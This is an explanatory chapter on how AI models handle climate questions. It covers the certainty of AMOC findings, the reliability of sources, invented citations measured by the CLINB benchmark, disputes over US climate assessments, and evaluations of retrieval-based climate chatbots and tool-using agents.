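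AR6 gives a separate level of certainty for each of its findings on the Atlantic overturning circulation. The circulation will very likely weaken this century under every scenario. The IPCC has low confidence in climate models' estimates of how much it will weaken, and medium confidence that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100. That last finding is easy to misstate as "a medium chance of collapse".

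Newer research has produced several numbers that seem to answer the official's question. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) discusses the first three in the table, and Polskie Radio reports the fourth.

| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Expected weakening by 2100 under intermediate emissions | Climate models, weighted by how well they match observations (2026) |
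| 37% | Share of climate models in which the AMOC eventually shuts down under intermediate emissions | Extrapolation from model runs (2025) |
| "More than 50%" | Chance of a shutdown, with no date | One scientist's judgement (April 2026) |
| About 10% | Chance of a collapse by 2100 if warming continues | One study using a climate model |

Channel 4 News has already confused two of these. It reported a more than 50% chance of a "catastrophic slowdown" by the end of the century, apparently combining the 51% weakening with the separate judgement about a shutdown. An assistant that searched the web could find that report and repeat the mistake with a citation. The models behind the 37% leave out important processes, including the effect of meltwater from Greenland, so that figure isn't a real-world probability either.

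The "more than 50%" comes from the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf. He used to put the chance at "maybe 5%", according to *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, an article on theweather.net. He has studied the AMOC for decades, so his view deserves weight, but other specialists are less sure. Laura Jackson of the Met Office told Live Science, in *'Nations need to prepare now'*, that it is still an open question which projections are most likely.

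"Collapse" also has more than one meaning. Keating explains that some researchers use it for a circulation that has settled below about 6 million cubic metres of water per second, compared with an average of about 17 million in recent measurements. Others use it for the moment when the circulation starts an almost irreversible decline, which could take a century to complete. A simulated AMOC could still be moving 12 million cubic metres per second in 2100 and already be collapsing in the second sense. A study described in *The Ocean Circulation That Persists Even After a Key AMOC Component Fails* (Scharping, 2026) suggests that overturning between the hemispheres could continue for centuries after deep water stops forming in the North Atlantic.

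### When experts disagree

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that the experts broadly agreed that warming will weaken the AMOC, and that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural variation. They disagreed about whether the AMOC has already weakened since about 1850 and whether it could "tip" under realistic warming. Dijkstra (2026) concludes in *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* that today's AMOC has more than one stable state. The experts at the meeting considered this plausible but could not agree on how likely warming is to push the circulation from one state to another.

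They also agreed that statistical early-warning signals can't yet reliably detect an approaching tipping point. This matters for an assistant because a 2023 study of sea surface temperatures produced an easily quoted date range for a collapse, 2037 to 2109. A model could report the range accurately and still mislead the official by leaving out specialists' doubts about the method.

Averaging expert opinions would hide their disagreement. In a 2007 study, Zickfeld, Levermann and their co-authors interviewed 12 experts about the chance of triggering a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation if the world warmed by 4°C by 2100. Eight put it clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40%. Suppose the 12 answers had been 0% from four experts, 10% from five and 50% from three. The average would be about 17%, an answer none of them gave. The average would be the same if all 12 had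 answered 17%, but an official should treat the two situations differently. When experts are split, evidence from the next few years could change the answer a great deal, which is a reason to keep plans flexible.

Models tend to understate such splits. When Buck and colleagues had a Gemini-based assistant draft an assessment of the AMOC in late 2025, the draft included a claim of scientific consensus that the circulation was weakening and that human influence was a significant cause. The climate scientists changed this to "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. They also replaced "medium confidence" in a long-term decline with "low confidence" in attributing such a decline solely to human activity, and added evidence of stability that the assistant had missed. The official would have had no specialists to make those corrections.

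### Rewriting a poor answer

A poor answer to the official would be "There is a 50% chance that the Atlantic circulation will collapse by 2100." It attaches a date to a judgement that had none, doesn't define collapse, and presents one scientist's view as settled. An adequate answer might read:

> The Atlantic overturning circulation will very likely weaken this century (a 90–100% chance, according to the IPCC's 2021 assessment), but scientists are much less sure by how much. One recent study estimates 18–43% by 2100 across a range of emissions scenarios, and another estimates 43–59% under intermediate emissions. Both ranges come from summaries, so they are worth checking against the original papers before you use them in a plan. The IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Experts disagree about whether warming could start an irreversible decline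 this century that would lead to a shutdown later. Published estimates of that risk use different definitions and dates, so no single percentage summarizes them fairly. The "more than 50%" in news reports from 2026 was one scientist's judgement.

The first two paragraphs show the official how sure scientists are and separate the well-supported finding from the disputed one. The last paragraph covers the assistant's own reliability and lists the figures that need checking.

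Someone who is just curious may not want three paragraphs, so the assistant could give a shorter answer that keeps the important distinctions: "The circulation will very likely weaken this century (a 90–100% chance). The IPCC doesn't expect an abrupt collapse before 2100, but has only medium confidence in that, and experts disagree about the risk in the longer term."

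## What counts as a reliable source

An official who reads that the Atlantic circulation may weaken by 18–43% by 2100 will want to know where that figure comes from. A link at the end of the sentence isn't enough, because it may be dead, or lead to an unrelated page or a study that most specialists doubt.

### Six conditions

Whether a source is reliable for a particular claim depends on six conditions, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Each example fails one condition but meets all those above it.

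1. The source exists. An assistant that cites "the report of the IPCC's Working Group IV on coastal defences" fails at once, because the IPCC has only three working groups.
2. The reader can open it. A planner asks how fast the land under a harbour is sinking, and the assistant cites a real journal article that only subscribers can read.
3. It supports the exact claim. Some answers that Huebscher and colleagues collected for the CLINB benchmark explained a set of simulations that used an atmospheric model called CAM5, but showed a diagram of CAM4, an earlier version.
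4. It is current. A user asks whether the highest emissions scenarios are still plausible, and the assistant says yes, citing a 2020 paper that defended them. UN scientists said in 2026 that a worst-case scenario was not plausible, according to Frazin (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*.
5. It is authoritative for that kind of claim. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), President Trump wrote that the UN had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The post is excellent evidence of the president's opinion and poor evidence about climate projections.
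6. It represents the wider evidence. An assistant cites only the recent study that expects the Atlantic circulation to weaken by 43–59%, and leaves out the one that estimates 18–43%.

Software can test whether a link works, but someone has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim, and judging a source's authority and balance takes knowledge of the field. Most people who ask a chatbot about the climate lack that knowledge, so they depend on the assistant to make those judgments.

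In his post, the president also confuses a scenario with a projection. Finding a scenario implausible does not show that the projections based on it were wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that many climate scientists said renewable energy and other factors have helped avert the most extreme warming, but serious risks remain. AR6's sea-level range for very high emissions remains valid, but planners have less reason to expect those emissions.

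### Links written from memory

Models that answer without searching often cite web pages that do not exist. In results published in November 2025, Huebscher and colleagues tested the six models in the CLINB benchmark, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with search switched off. They instructed each model to give a valid web address for every source, then checked the addresses with software. Depending on the model, 10–25% of the references were invented. The rate was about 25% for OpenAI's o3, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on both the number of links and their validity.

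If these errors are independent, an answer with five references has a 59% chance of containing no invented links at the lower rate and a 24% chance at the higher rate.

Images were a bigger problem. Most models left them out when the prompt made them optional. When the researchers required an image, the models invented 50–80% of the links.

A language model can reproduce an article's findings much more easily than its exact web address. The address may appear only rarely in the training text, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. A model that has learned a publisher's usual format can easily produce a false address that looks real.

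The percentages could overstate or understate bad sourcing. They could be too high because a model might name a real paper and get only its link wrong, and because an automatic check can't easily tell an invented link from one that used to work. They could be too low because a working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim, and CLINB did not count those.

The model that judged the answers also failed to read up to half of the sources, some because of paywalls. Claude Opus 4.1 cited the highest share of paywalled pages, which Huebscher and colleagues take as a sign that it was citing peer-reviewed research. Ordinary readers may therefore have the most trouble checking the strongest evidence. An assistant can help by linking to a free copy of the paper or to the IPCC chapter that assesses it, which is also free.

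### When the assistant searches

An assistant with web search can copy addresses from the search results, so it should seldom need to invent one, but the pages it cites may not support what it writes. Bulian and colleagues report that when researchers assessed four search engines that generated their own answers in 2023, the cited pages fully supported only half of the responses. The more fluent and useful answers tended to have less support. Search products have changed a great deal since then, so the figure shows what can go wrong but is weak evidence about today's assistants.

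Whether a system searches before or after drafting an answer can also affect what it finds. Huebscher and colleagues produced some of the early answers for CLINB by having Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the question from memory, suggest searches on the answer's main points, filter the results and then revise the answer with citations. A system that works this way searches for pages about claims it has already made, so it may miss studies that contradict them. A separate search for contrary evidence would reduce that risk.

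These answers averaged 9.2 references, compared with 4.8 in the hybrid answers that people had edited. The researchers infer that editors cut many of the sources the model suggested. The model may have padded its lists, or editors may have removed sources they had no time to read. Both the experts and the model judge later gave the hybrid answers low marks for citations.

### Attribution and quality

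An answer can cite a sound source for every statement and still mislead. Suppose someone asks whether the current warming is natural, and an assistant replies, citing sound sources, that the climate changed long before humans existed and that the sun's output varies. Both statements are true, but together they wrongly suggest that the warming is natural. A reply that humans have caused practically all the warming since 1850–1900 would be far better, even without a citation.

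In the autumn of 2023, Bulian and colleagues had people check GPT-4's main statements against Wikipedia, which fully or partially supported 67% of them. But this support was practically unrelated to the four knowledge scores that raters gave the answers, with correlations between –0.06 and 0.03.

The method may have hidden a weak relationship. Wikipedia does not cover everything, so a correct statement from the technical literature could count as unsupported. Disagreement among the raters also pulls correlations towards zero. There was a hint of a pattern in the worst scores, which were higher for accuracy but lower for completeness among fully supported answers than among the rest. Checking sources may therefore catch some of the worst mistakes.

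The experts' scores in CLINB, from 2025, show a similar separation between whole systems. Higher scores are better.

| System | Citations | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1244 | 1067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 970 |
| GPT-5 | 970 | 975 |
| Hybrid answers | 842 | 831 |
| o3 | 808 | 1078 |

The model that invented a quarter of its links ranked last for citations but shared first place for knowledge, because its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was within the margin of error. The hybrid answers were weak on both citations and knowledge.

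A good answer without sources is of limited use to a planner, who has to show colleagues, and perhaps a public inquiry, where a number came from.

### Which source for which claim

CLINB instructed models to prioritise peer-reviewed articles and favour newer evidence. This is sensible general advice, but following it literally would rank one paper from last month above an IPCC assessment of thousands of papers, which is the wrong order for many questions. The table gives a more defensible order for five types of claim.

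| Type of claim | Sources, best first |
|---|---|
| What scientists conclude about the global climate | IPCC assessment, national assessment, single study, agency dataset, advocacy report |
| Climate risks within one country | National assessment, IPCC assessment, single study, agency dataset, advocacy report |
| A recent measurement, such as last month's carbon dioxide level | Agency dataset, single study, the latest assessment, advocacy report |
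| A result newer than the latest assessment | The study itself, then any others on the same question |
| What a campaign group wants | The group's own report |

An IPCC assessment is the best source for general conclusions because it evaluates the whole literature. A national assessment can go into more detail about a country's own roads, farms and coasts. A single study is the best source for its own findings, but not for whether later research will confirm them.

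A dataset records what happened but not why. For example, a tide gauge measures how much the sea rises against a quay but cannot show how much of that rise comes from the quay sinking.

Advocacy reports rank low as sources on scientific questions because their writers select evidence that serves a goal. Individual figures in them may still be correct, and an assistant that finds a useful one should trace it to the original source and cite that instead.

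The order also assumes that each source went through its normal process, which a reader cannot tell from the title.

### Official sources in the United States

A simpler rule would be to trust whatever is official. The United States put that rule to a hard test in 2025 and 2026.

US law requires the government to publish a National Climate Assessment every four years. Federal agencies and hundreds of outside experts contribute to it, according to GPS Daily's *US to rewrite its past national climate reports*. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed a draft of the fifth edition, which came out in 2023.

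In April 2025 the Trump administration halted work on the sixth edition, due in 2028. It dismissed more than 400 scientists working on it, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that the assessment programme's website, the main public route to all the earlier editions, went offline three months later. When CNN asked why, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, "Because we're reviewing them," and promised updated reports.

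The independent website Climate.us put up a copy of the 2023 edition, according to its *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). The text was the same, but links to the original address no longer worked. CLINB's link check ran later in 2025, so it could have counted a model's correct citation of the old address as invented.

### The Energy Department's report

On 29 July 2025 the Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by five scientists whom its secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen. They concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed", according to Eos, an Earth science magazine. They also wrote that historical data did not support claims that storms had become more frequent or intense.

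The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, which determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions from vehicles and power plants depend on this finding.

Wright had convened the five scientists, known as the Climate Working Group, to "provide clarity and balance". In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls them top people in the field. A minority of scientists can be right, and a government is entitled to ask for a dissenting view. But the National Academies did their own review that September and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that later evidence had strengthened it.

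The group's statement about storms partly matches AR6's low confidence in trends in tropical cyclone frequency. However, Allan and colleagues also judge it likely that the proportion of these storms reaching major strength has grown over the past four decades. An assistant that repeated only the Energy Department's conclusion would leave that out, and the user would have no reason to suspect the omission because the citation would be genuine, recent and official.

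### What the courts have decided

The campaign groups Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how the Energy Department had set up the working group. On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the working group was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires openness from bodies advising the government. He found that the government had since remedied the secrecy by disclosing records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law.

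Young ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the science was right. A reader could miss this in the winning side's press release, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). The headline is accurate, but the release also calls the group's work "dangerously slanted", which is the campaigners' own opinion.

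The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, and a coalition of states, cities and environmental groups challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In a July motion that Menton quotes, they argued that the EPA had relied on the working group's draft in its proposal, then substituted a new analysis and claimed that the final rule did not rely on the draft. Six months after the case began, the court still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on 15 August. The blog rejects much of mainstream climate science and would be a poor source on how warming affects storms, but it is more usable for the state of a court case because anyone can check its account against the court's records.

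An assistant would have made a confident error in mid-August 2026 if it had told a user that a court had rejected the report's science or that judges had upheld the repeal.

### Amending the 2023 assessment

*The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration had revived the assessment programme under Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who often criticises climate science on social media. On 25 August the administration proposed an amendment to the 2023 assessment, under which federal agencies should not treat its highest emissions scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant".

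A defender of the change told The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, that scientists had meant these scenarios as stress tests, but people had come to treat them as the expected future. He argued that officials make poor decisions when they plan for something implausible.

Bob Kopp, a sea-level scientist at Rutgers University, agrees that such scenarios are not "business as usual". But in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), he asked the government to withdraw the whole amendment because he found it scientifically unsound and poorly documented. He thinks the question belongs in the sixth assessment, with its usual peer review. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*, the California Attorney General objects that the amendment does not identify who prepared and reviewed it. Pacenza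 and colleagues point out that the amendment adds no matching caveat to the most optimistic scenario.

The administration's main point about the scenarios is sound, since even a critic like Kopp accepts it, but the word "policy-relevant" goes further. A coastal hospital might reasonably plan for an outcome nobody expects, and lower emissions could cause warming close to that of the highest scenarios if the climate is more sensitive than scientists think. Readers also don't know who wrote or reviewed the amendment, so they have little basis for trusting its other statements.

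An assistant that accepted only federal web addresses would have cited the Energy Department's report and rejected the Climate.us copy of the 2023 assessment, although the assessment had many more authors and much stronger review. One that dismissed everything from the Trump administration would have missed a fair correction about scenarios. Official documents are still the best source for the government's position.

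The title of the next assessment may be no better a guide to reliability than the web address. Wielicki's office is responsible for the sixth edition, and some of the dismissed scientists have decided to continue their work outside the government, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). If both groups publish, an assistant will have to compare who wrote each report, what evidence they used and how they dealt with reviewers' objections.

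## Answering from approved reports

A developer can settle many questions about sources in advance by choosing a set of trusted reports and instructing the model to answer only from them. This largely prevents invented references, but it does not prevent confident errors. The system can retrieve the wrong passage, the model can misread the right one, or the passage itself can be out of date.

### From report to answer

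Retrieval starts with splitting the reports into passages short enough to search. Biswas and colleagues, who built the UK Climate Projections chatbot, tried passages of 1,000 characters and found that they often ended mid-paragraph. This can separate a number from its scenario or baseline.

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C estimated that the world had warmed by 0.87°C by 2006–2015, leaving 0.63°C before the 1.5°C limit. AR6 revised the warming estimate to 0.94°C, leaving 0.56°C, according to the IPCC's *Figure Cross-Chapter Box CLIMATE.2*. If a passage contains only the words "a further 0.63°C of warming", an assistant could add this to AR6's 0.94°C and overstate the warming left before the limit by about an eighth.

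An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The embedding model used in both ChatClimate and the UK chatbot works only on text, so the search misses whatever a report shows in a map or graph. It could find the caption of AR6's sea-level chart, but not the height of a curve in 2070. Complex page layouts also meant that automatic extraction from the UK documents often produced fragments in the wrong order, which Biswas and colleagues had to correct by hand.

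To match a question to passages, the system turns the question into a vector as well. If the question's numbers are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and a passage's are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the passage's score is

*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + *q*₃*p*₃ + …

The highest-scoring passages go to the model. *chatClimate* (Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that passed on the top five. A passage scores high when it is close to the question in topic and wording, even if it does not answer the question. Two sentences about sea level in 2100 may differ only in whether "low" or "very high" comes before "emissions", so a planner who asks about one scenario may get figures for the other.

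The model then writes an answer using the passages, the question and a set of instructions. The UK chatbot's instructions prohibit outside information, with "under no circumstances" in capital letters, and require the model to check that everything in its answer appears in the passages. This check does little good if the question rests on a false premise. One of the questions for ChatClimate was "Will glaciers in Scotland melt?" Scotland has no glaciers, but a search for the question finds accurate passages about glaciers losing ice around the world. The version of ChatClimate that could add GPT-4's own knowledge replied that Scotland's glaciers would very likely melt. The version limited to AR6 replied that it did not have enough information, which was safer but did not correct the user's mistake.

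Finally, the model attaches citations by copying the report name and page stored with each passage. A citation can give the correct page and still mislead, because IPCC reports often describe what earlier reports found. A reader who sees "AR6" beside a number from an earlier report will assume that the number is AR6's own conclusion.

### ChatClimate's 13 questions

Vaghefi and colleagues tested ChatClimate in early 2023 with GPT-4. They put 13 questions to three versions:

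- GPT-4 alone, with no documents.
- GPT-4 with five passages from AR6 and instructions to use nothing else.
- A hybrid, which had the same passages but could add its own knowledge if it labelled which parts came from where.

IPCC authors on the research team scored each answer for accuracy from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows the scores for the two questions the researchers analysed in most detail.

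| Question | GPT-4 alone | AR6 only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still possible to limit warming to 1.5°C? | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| When will we reach 1.5°C? | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The researchers concluded that the hybrid gave the most accurate answers overall. This is weak evidence because the team judged its own system on only 13 questions. The scorers could also have recognised the versions, since only two versions cited pages of AR6.

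Even an answer with full marks could omit an important qualification. The hybrid's answer to the first question was that carbon dioxide emissions from energy "must fall" by 87–97% by 2050. The AR6 passage gives this as an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In a quarter of those scenarios, emissions fell by less than 87%. An energy ministry reading the answer could easily mistake 87% for the minimum cut required.

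*AI-Chatbots help understand IPCC Reports*, the team's article for general readers, presents the ability to tell users when the documents contain no answer as a key advantage of retrieval. The hybrid partly loses this advantage because it can fill gaps in AR6 from its own knowledge. That may be why it scored higher, but it can also introduce errors, such as references to glaciers in Scotland, which has none.

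### "When will we reach 1.5°C?"

All three versions gave the same dates, 2030 to 2052. The range comes from the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018), which states that warming is likely to reach 1.5°C between those years "if it continues to increase at the current rate". Human activity had caused about 1.0°C of warming by then, and the report's first chapter assumed that warming would continue at 0.2°C per decade. The remaining 0.5°C would therefore take 25 years, which puts the middle of the range in the early 2040s.

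AR6 gave earlier dates in 2021, with best estimates from 2030 to 2035 depending on the emissions scenario (Hausfather, 2021, *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C*). AR6 identified the first 20-year period with average warming of 1.5°C, and Hausfather uses the midpoint of that period as the crossing date. Under intermediate emissions, the best estimate is about 2030. According to AR6, the world is very likely to cross by the mid-2040s in that scenario, so 2052 is outside the range.

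It would also be wrong to say that the IPCC brought the date forward by ten years, as some newspapers reported in 2021. RealClimate argued that a rigorous comparison of the two reports does not support this. Hausfather found a more comparable estimate in a table in the 2018 report's supplementary material, which put the crossing at about 2033 to 2035 in scenarios with strong emission cuts. That is nearly the same as AR6's estimate. A text search would be much more likely to find the headline sentence than a number in that table.

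The latest estimate is more precise because the threshold is now close. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its rate at 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. At the central rate, the remaining 0.13°C would take about 4.8 years, so warming would reach 1.5°C in 2030. The range of rates gives dates from about 2028 to 2032. Earth System Science Data's summary of the paper, published in June 2026, similarly projects that warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years.

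| Estimate | When warming reaches 1.5°C |
|---|---|
| IPCC special report, 2018 | 2030–2052, if the rate at the time continued |
| AR6, 2021 | 2030–2035, best estimates across scenarios |
| Forster and colleagues, 2026 | About 2030 at the current rate |

If warming continued at 0.27°C per decade, it would reach about 2.1°C by 2052. A user who took 2052 as a plausible date for reaching 1.5°C would then be planning for about 0.6°C too little warming.

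ChatClimate's collection consisted of AR6 volumes, so the older estimate entered through a quotation. The system retrieved a passage from the first chapter of AR6's physical science volume that begins "The SR1.5 concluded", using the IPCC's abbreviation for the 2018 report. Both versions with retrieval left out those words, kept "high confidence" and cited AR6. The page number and every copied word were correct, but a reader would take the range for the IPCC's latest view, although the same volume contained a newer estimate.

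GPT-4 alone attributed the range to the IPCC without naming a report. It also kept the condition about the rate of warming and added that the date depended on emissions. Its answer was arguably the least misleading of the three, but it scored only 2, while the hybrid scored 5. The dates were identical, so the scorers may have been giving credit for page references.

The agreement between the three versions also did little to confirm the range. All three ran on GPT-4, and Vaghefi and colleagues reasoned that the dates must have been in its training text as well as in the retrieved passage. Both sources drew on the same 2018 estimate.

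Adding the 2026 paper to the collection would help, but it might not be enough. The 2018 sentence matches the question almost word for word, and the similarity score doesn't depend on age. The system would also need to store each estimate's original date and rank newer estimates higher for quantities that change.

### Faithfulness

Developers often test retrieval by measuring faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Suppose a planner asks about sea level under intermediate emissions, the system retrieves the right passage from AR6, and the answer makes five claims:

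1. The global average sea level will keep rising this century.
2. The amount depends on emissions.
3. The IPCC measures the rise from 1995–2014.
4. It has medium confidence in the likely range.
5. That range reaches 0.96 metres by 2100.

The passage supports the first four of the five claims, so faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. But AR6's range stops at 0.76 metres, and the unsupported claim is the only one that would determine the wall's height. Because the measure gives every claim equal weight, an answer with the right height and a wrong remark about the baseline would also score 0.8.

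A perfect faithfulness score doesn't show that an answer is true either. ChatClimate's AR6-only answer about 1.5°C repeated its passage almost exactly, so it would score 1.0 today, just as it would have in 2023, even though the estimate is now eight years old. The score also doesn't show whether the system found the right passage. An answer that accurately reports the sea-level range for very high emissions is fully faithful to its source, even if the user asked about low emissions.

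### The UK Climate Projections chatbot

Biswas and colleagues compared 14 retrieval setups for the UK chatbot, all using GPT-3.5. Some were meant to keep passages from losing their context. One method searched by paragraph but gave the model the whole section around each match. Another used summaries to pick out 15 or 20 relevant documents, then searched only those. Later versions used another model to rerank the passages, or searched with several rewordings of the question.

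The researchers tested the versions on 250 questions that GPT-4 had written from the documents, and scored the answers automatically for faithfulness, relevance and coverage. GPT-3.5 identified the claims for the faithfulness score. For relevance, a model wrote questions that the answer might be answering, and the researchers measured how similar these were to the real question. Coverage was the share of the names, keywords and numbers in the passages that also appeared in the answer.

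All 14 versions scored between 0.81 and 0.93 for faithfulness. A score of 0.92 would mean that about one claim in 12 lacked support. But the formula in the paper's appendix divides the number of claims in the answer by the number in the passages, which would measure how much of the source the answer uses. If the researchers calculated the scores that way, the scores are weak evidence of how many claims lacked support.

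Coverage was lower, at 0.32 to 0.38, though still above the 0.26 that GPT-3.5 scored without documents. The UK chatbot's answers scored higher than GPT-3.5's on 72–87% of the questions. This is a modest achievement, since the chatbot was given the documents and GPT-3.5 had to produce the same names and numbers without them. High coverage isn't always desirable, because a user may need just one number from a passage.

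Ten Met Office staff then rated two of the best versions on their answers to four real helpdesk questions. The researchers had chosen these questions partly because they were easy to review.

| Measure | Reranking only | Reranking and three rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Relevance | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Staff who preferred its answers | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

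The version that scored lower on all three automatic measures was more popular. This could be chance, since the test involved ten people and four questions, but the result doesn't support choosing a climate assistant by small differences in such scores.

On average, the staff agreed that both versions' answers were relevant, understandable, specific, comprehensive and authoritative, though comprehensiveness was the weakest point. In a second exercise, each person had 30 minutes to find out, using their preferred version, how 30 large new coastal buildings for the Ministry of Defence could stay cool in future. Broad questions worked better than specific ones. One tester complained that the chatbot's answers were vague because it had "just a headline message" and no access to the underlying data.

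Some staff also noticed that the chatbot left out information they knew was in the archive. The researchers found that this happened either because the search missed relevant passages or because the model received them and did not use them. A council officer with no experience of the archive would be unlikely to notice that anything was missing. In mid-2025 the Met Office was still testing the chatbot internally as a prototype.

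### Better retrieval without better answers

Retrieval can find the wrong passage. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tested whether a better search would improve a system's answers, using 947 documents about AI policy. They trained the search component on questions about the documents, then asked the whole system 300 questions based on expert commentary. Mistral 7B, a small open model, generated the answers.

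The training improved the search by one common measure, but it did not improve the answers. The measure gives 1 point if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, half a point if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on. The average rose from 0.64 to 0.75 in the best version.

| System | Answer accuracy (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B without documents | 0.581 |
| Mistral 7B with the original search | 0.605 |
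| Mistral 7B with the trained search | 0.580 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 0.777 |

The clear improvement in search had no visible benefit for the user. With 300 questions, chance could explain the differences between the three Mistral scores, so they do not show that better search made the answers worse. One reason for the lack of benefit may be that the trained search put a relevant passage nearer the top but found fewer of the relevant passages overall. In the best version, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first 20 results fell from 59% to 48%.

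The individual mistakes are more worrying. Some questions were about recent policies missing from the collection. The search returned related but older documents, and the model answered confidently from them. Mathur and colleagues found that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident errors of this kind, presumably because a closer match looks like better evidence. Because governments borrow each other's wording, the search also returned passages from the wrong country, and the model attributed one country's rules to another.

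The same could easily happen with climate policy. A negotiator might ask about a country's new emissions target when the collection contains only the previous one. The old plan will score highly because it covers the same country and subject in much the same language. When information is missing, the UK chatbot's instructions sensibly allow the model to ask the user once for more detail. If that does not help, it should say it is unsure and recommend the Met Office's helpdesk. But this fallback works only if the model detects that the information is missing, and it may not do so when an outdated plan appears to answer the question.

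GPT-5.4's higher score does not mean that assistants should do without documents. Mathur and colleagues attribute the score mainly to the model's size and training, and they did not test GPT-5.4 with retrieval. They also note that questions about missing policies disadvantage their own system. A larger model might be better at noticing when a passage concerns the wrong country or year.

### Querying a simulator

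Reports contain only the results that their authors chose to print. If a planner wants results for a combination of place, year and emissions that no report covers, an assistant can run a simulator or query a dataset.

*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to a climate emulator, a fast approximation of full climate models. The emulator estimates surface temperature from emissions of two greenhouse gases and two air pollutants. The language model reads the question and the emulator's handbook, works out the settings and runs the emulator. A template turns the emulator's numbers into text.

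One test question asked how much Syktyvkar, a city in northern Russia, would warm between 2006 and 2040 in a low-emissions scenario with specified increases in carbon dioxide and methane. The reference answer, 0.29°C, is not in AR6. It also has no uncertainty range, so an assistant that repeated it to a city official would imply that the emulator can predict one city's temperature to a hundredth of a degree.

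SimulRAG has the model write five answers from memory and breaks them into separate claims. It estimates how certain each claim is from how well the five answers support it, and uses another model to judge whether the emulator could check it. It then uses the emulator's results to correct only claims that are both uncertain and checkable. A wrong claim that all five answers repeat may therefore escape checking, as the range 2030 to 2052 might have.

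Xu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about climate, influenza and city traffic. On average, its answers contained 30.4% more true claims than those of the strongest simpler method, and the proportion of true claims was 16.3% higher. But the reference answers came from the same simulators that the system consulted. A claim that a simulator could check therefore counted as true if it agreed with the simulator, which may itself be wrong about Syktyvkar.

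The system also set aside about a third of the climate claims, on average, as outside the emulator's scope. An emulator that produces temperatures cannot check claims about the cost of a sea wall or the causes of a drought. An assistant could therefore give a checked temperature beside an unchecked explanation, and the reader needs to know which parts were checked.

### Choosing the right dataset and place

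*GCA Framework* (Sheikh, Shehzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gulf Climate Agent, a system for six Gulf states that has a wider set of tools. It can look up past weather, forecast air quality, estimate river flow and compare satellite images. The agent uses a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which the researchers trained further on questions and answers about the region.

The test measured whether this and other models could call the tools correctly and then give the right answer. A format error is a call that the software cannot run. An argument error is a missing or incorrect input, such as the place or date. The "no call" column shows how often a model failed to use a tool when it needed one.

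| Model | Format errors | Argument errors | No call | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Climate Agent | 12.7% | 8.3% | 3.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 11.9% | 6.4% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.6% | 14.7% | 7.1% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3% | 16.5% | 6.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 46.7% | 38.2% | 21.5% | 52.3% |

After the extra training, a model that had used tools poorly matched three much larger models, though newer versions have since replaced all three. It leads GPT-5 by less than 2 points. The researchers' manually annotated test set has 91 questions, so if the final scores come from that set, the gap is about two questions.

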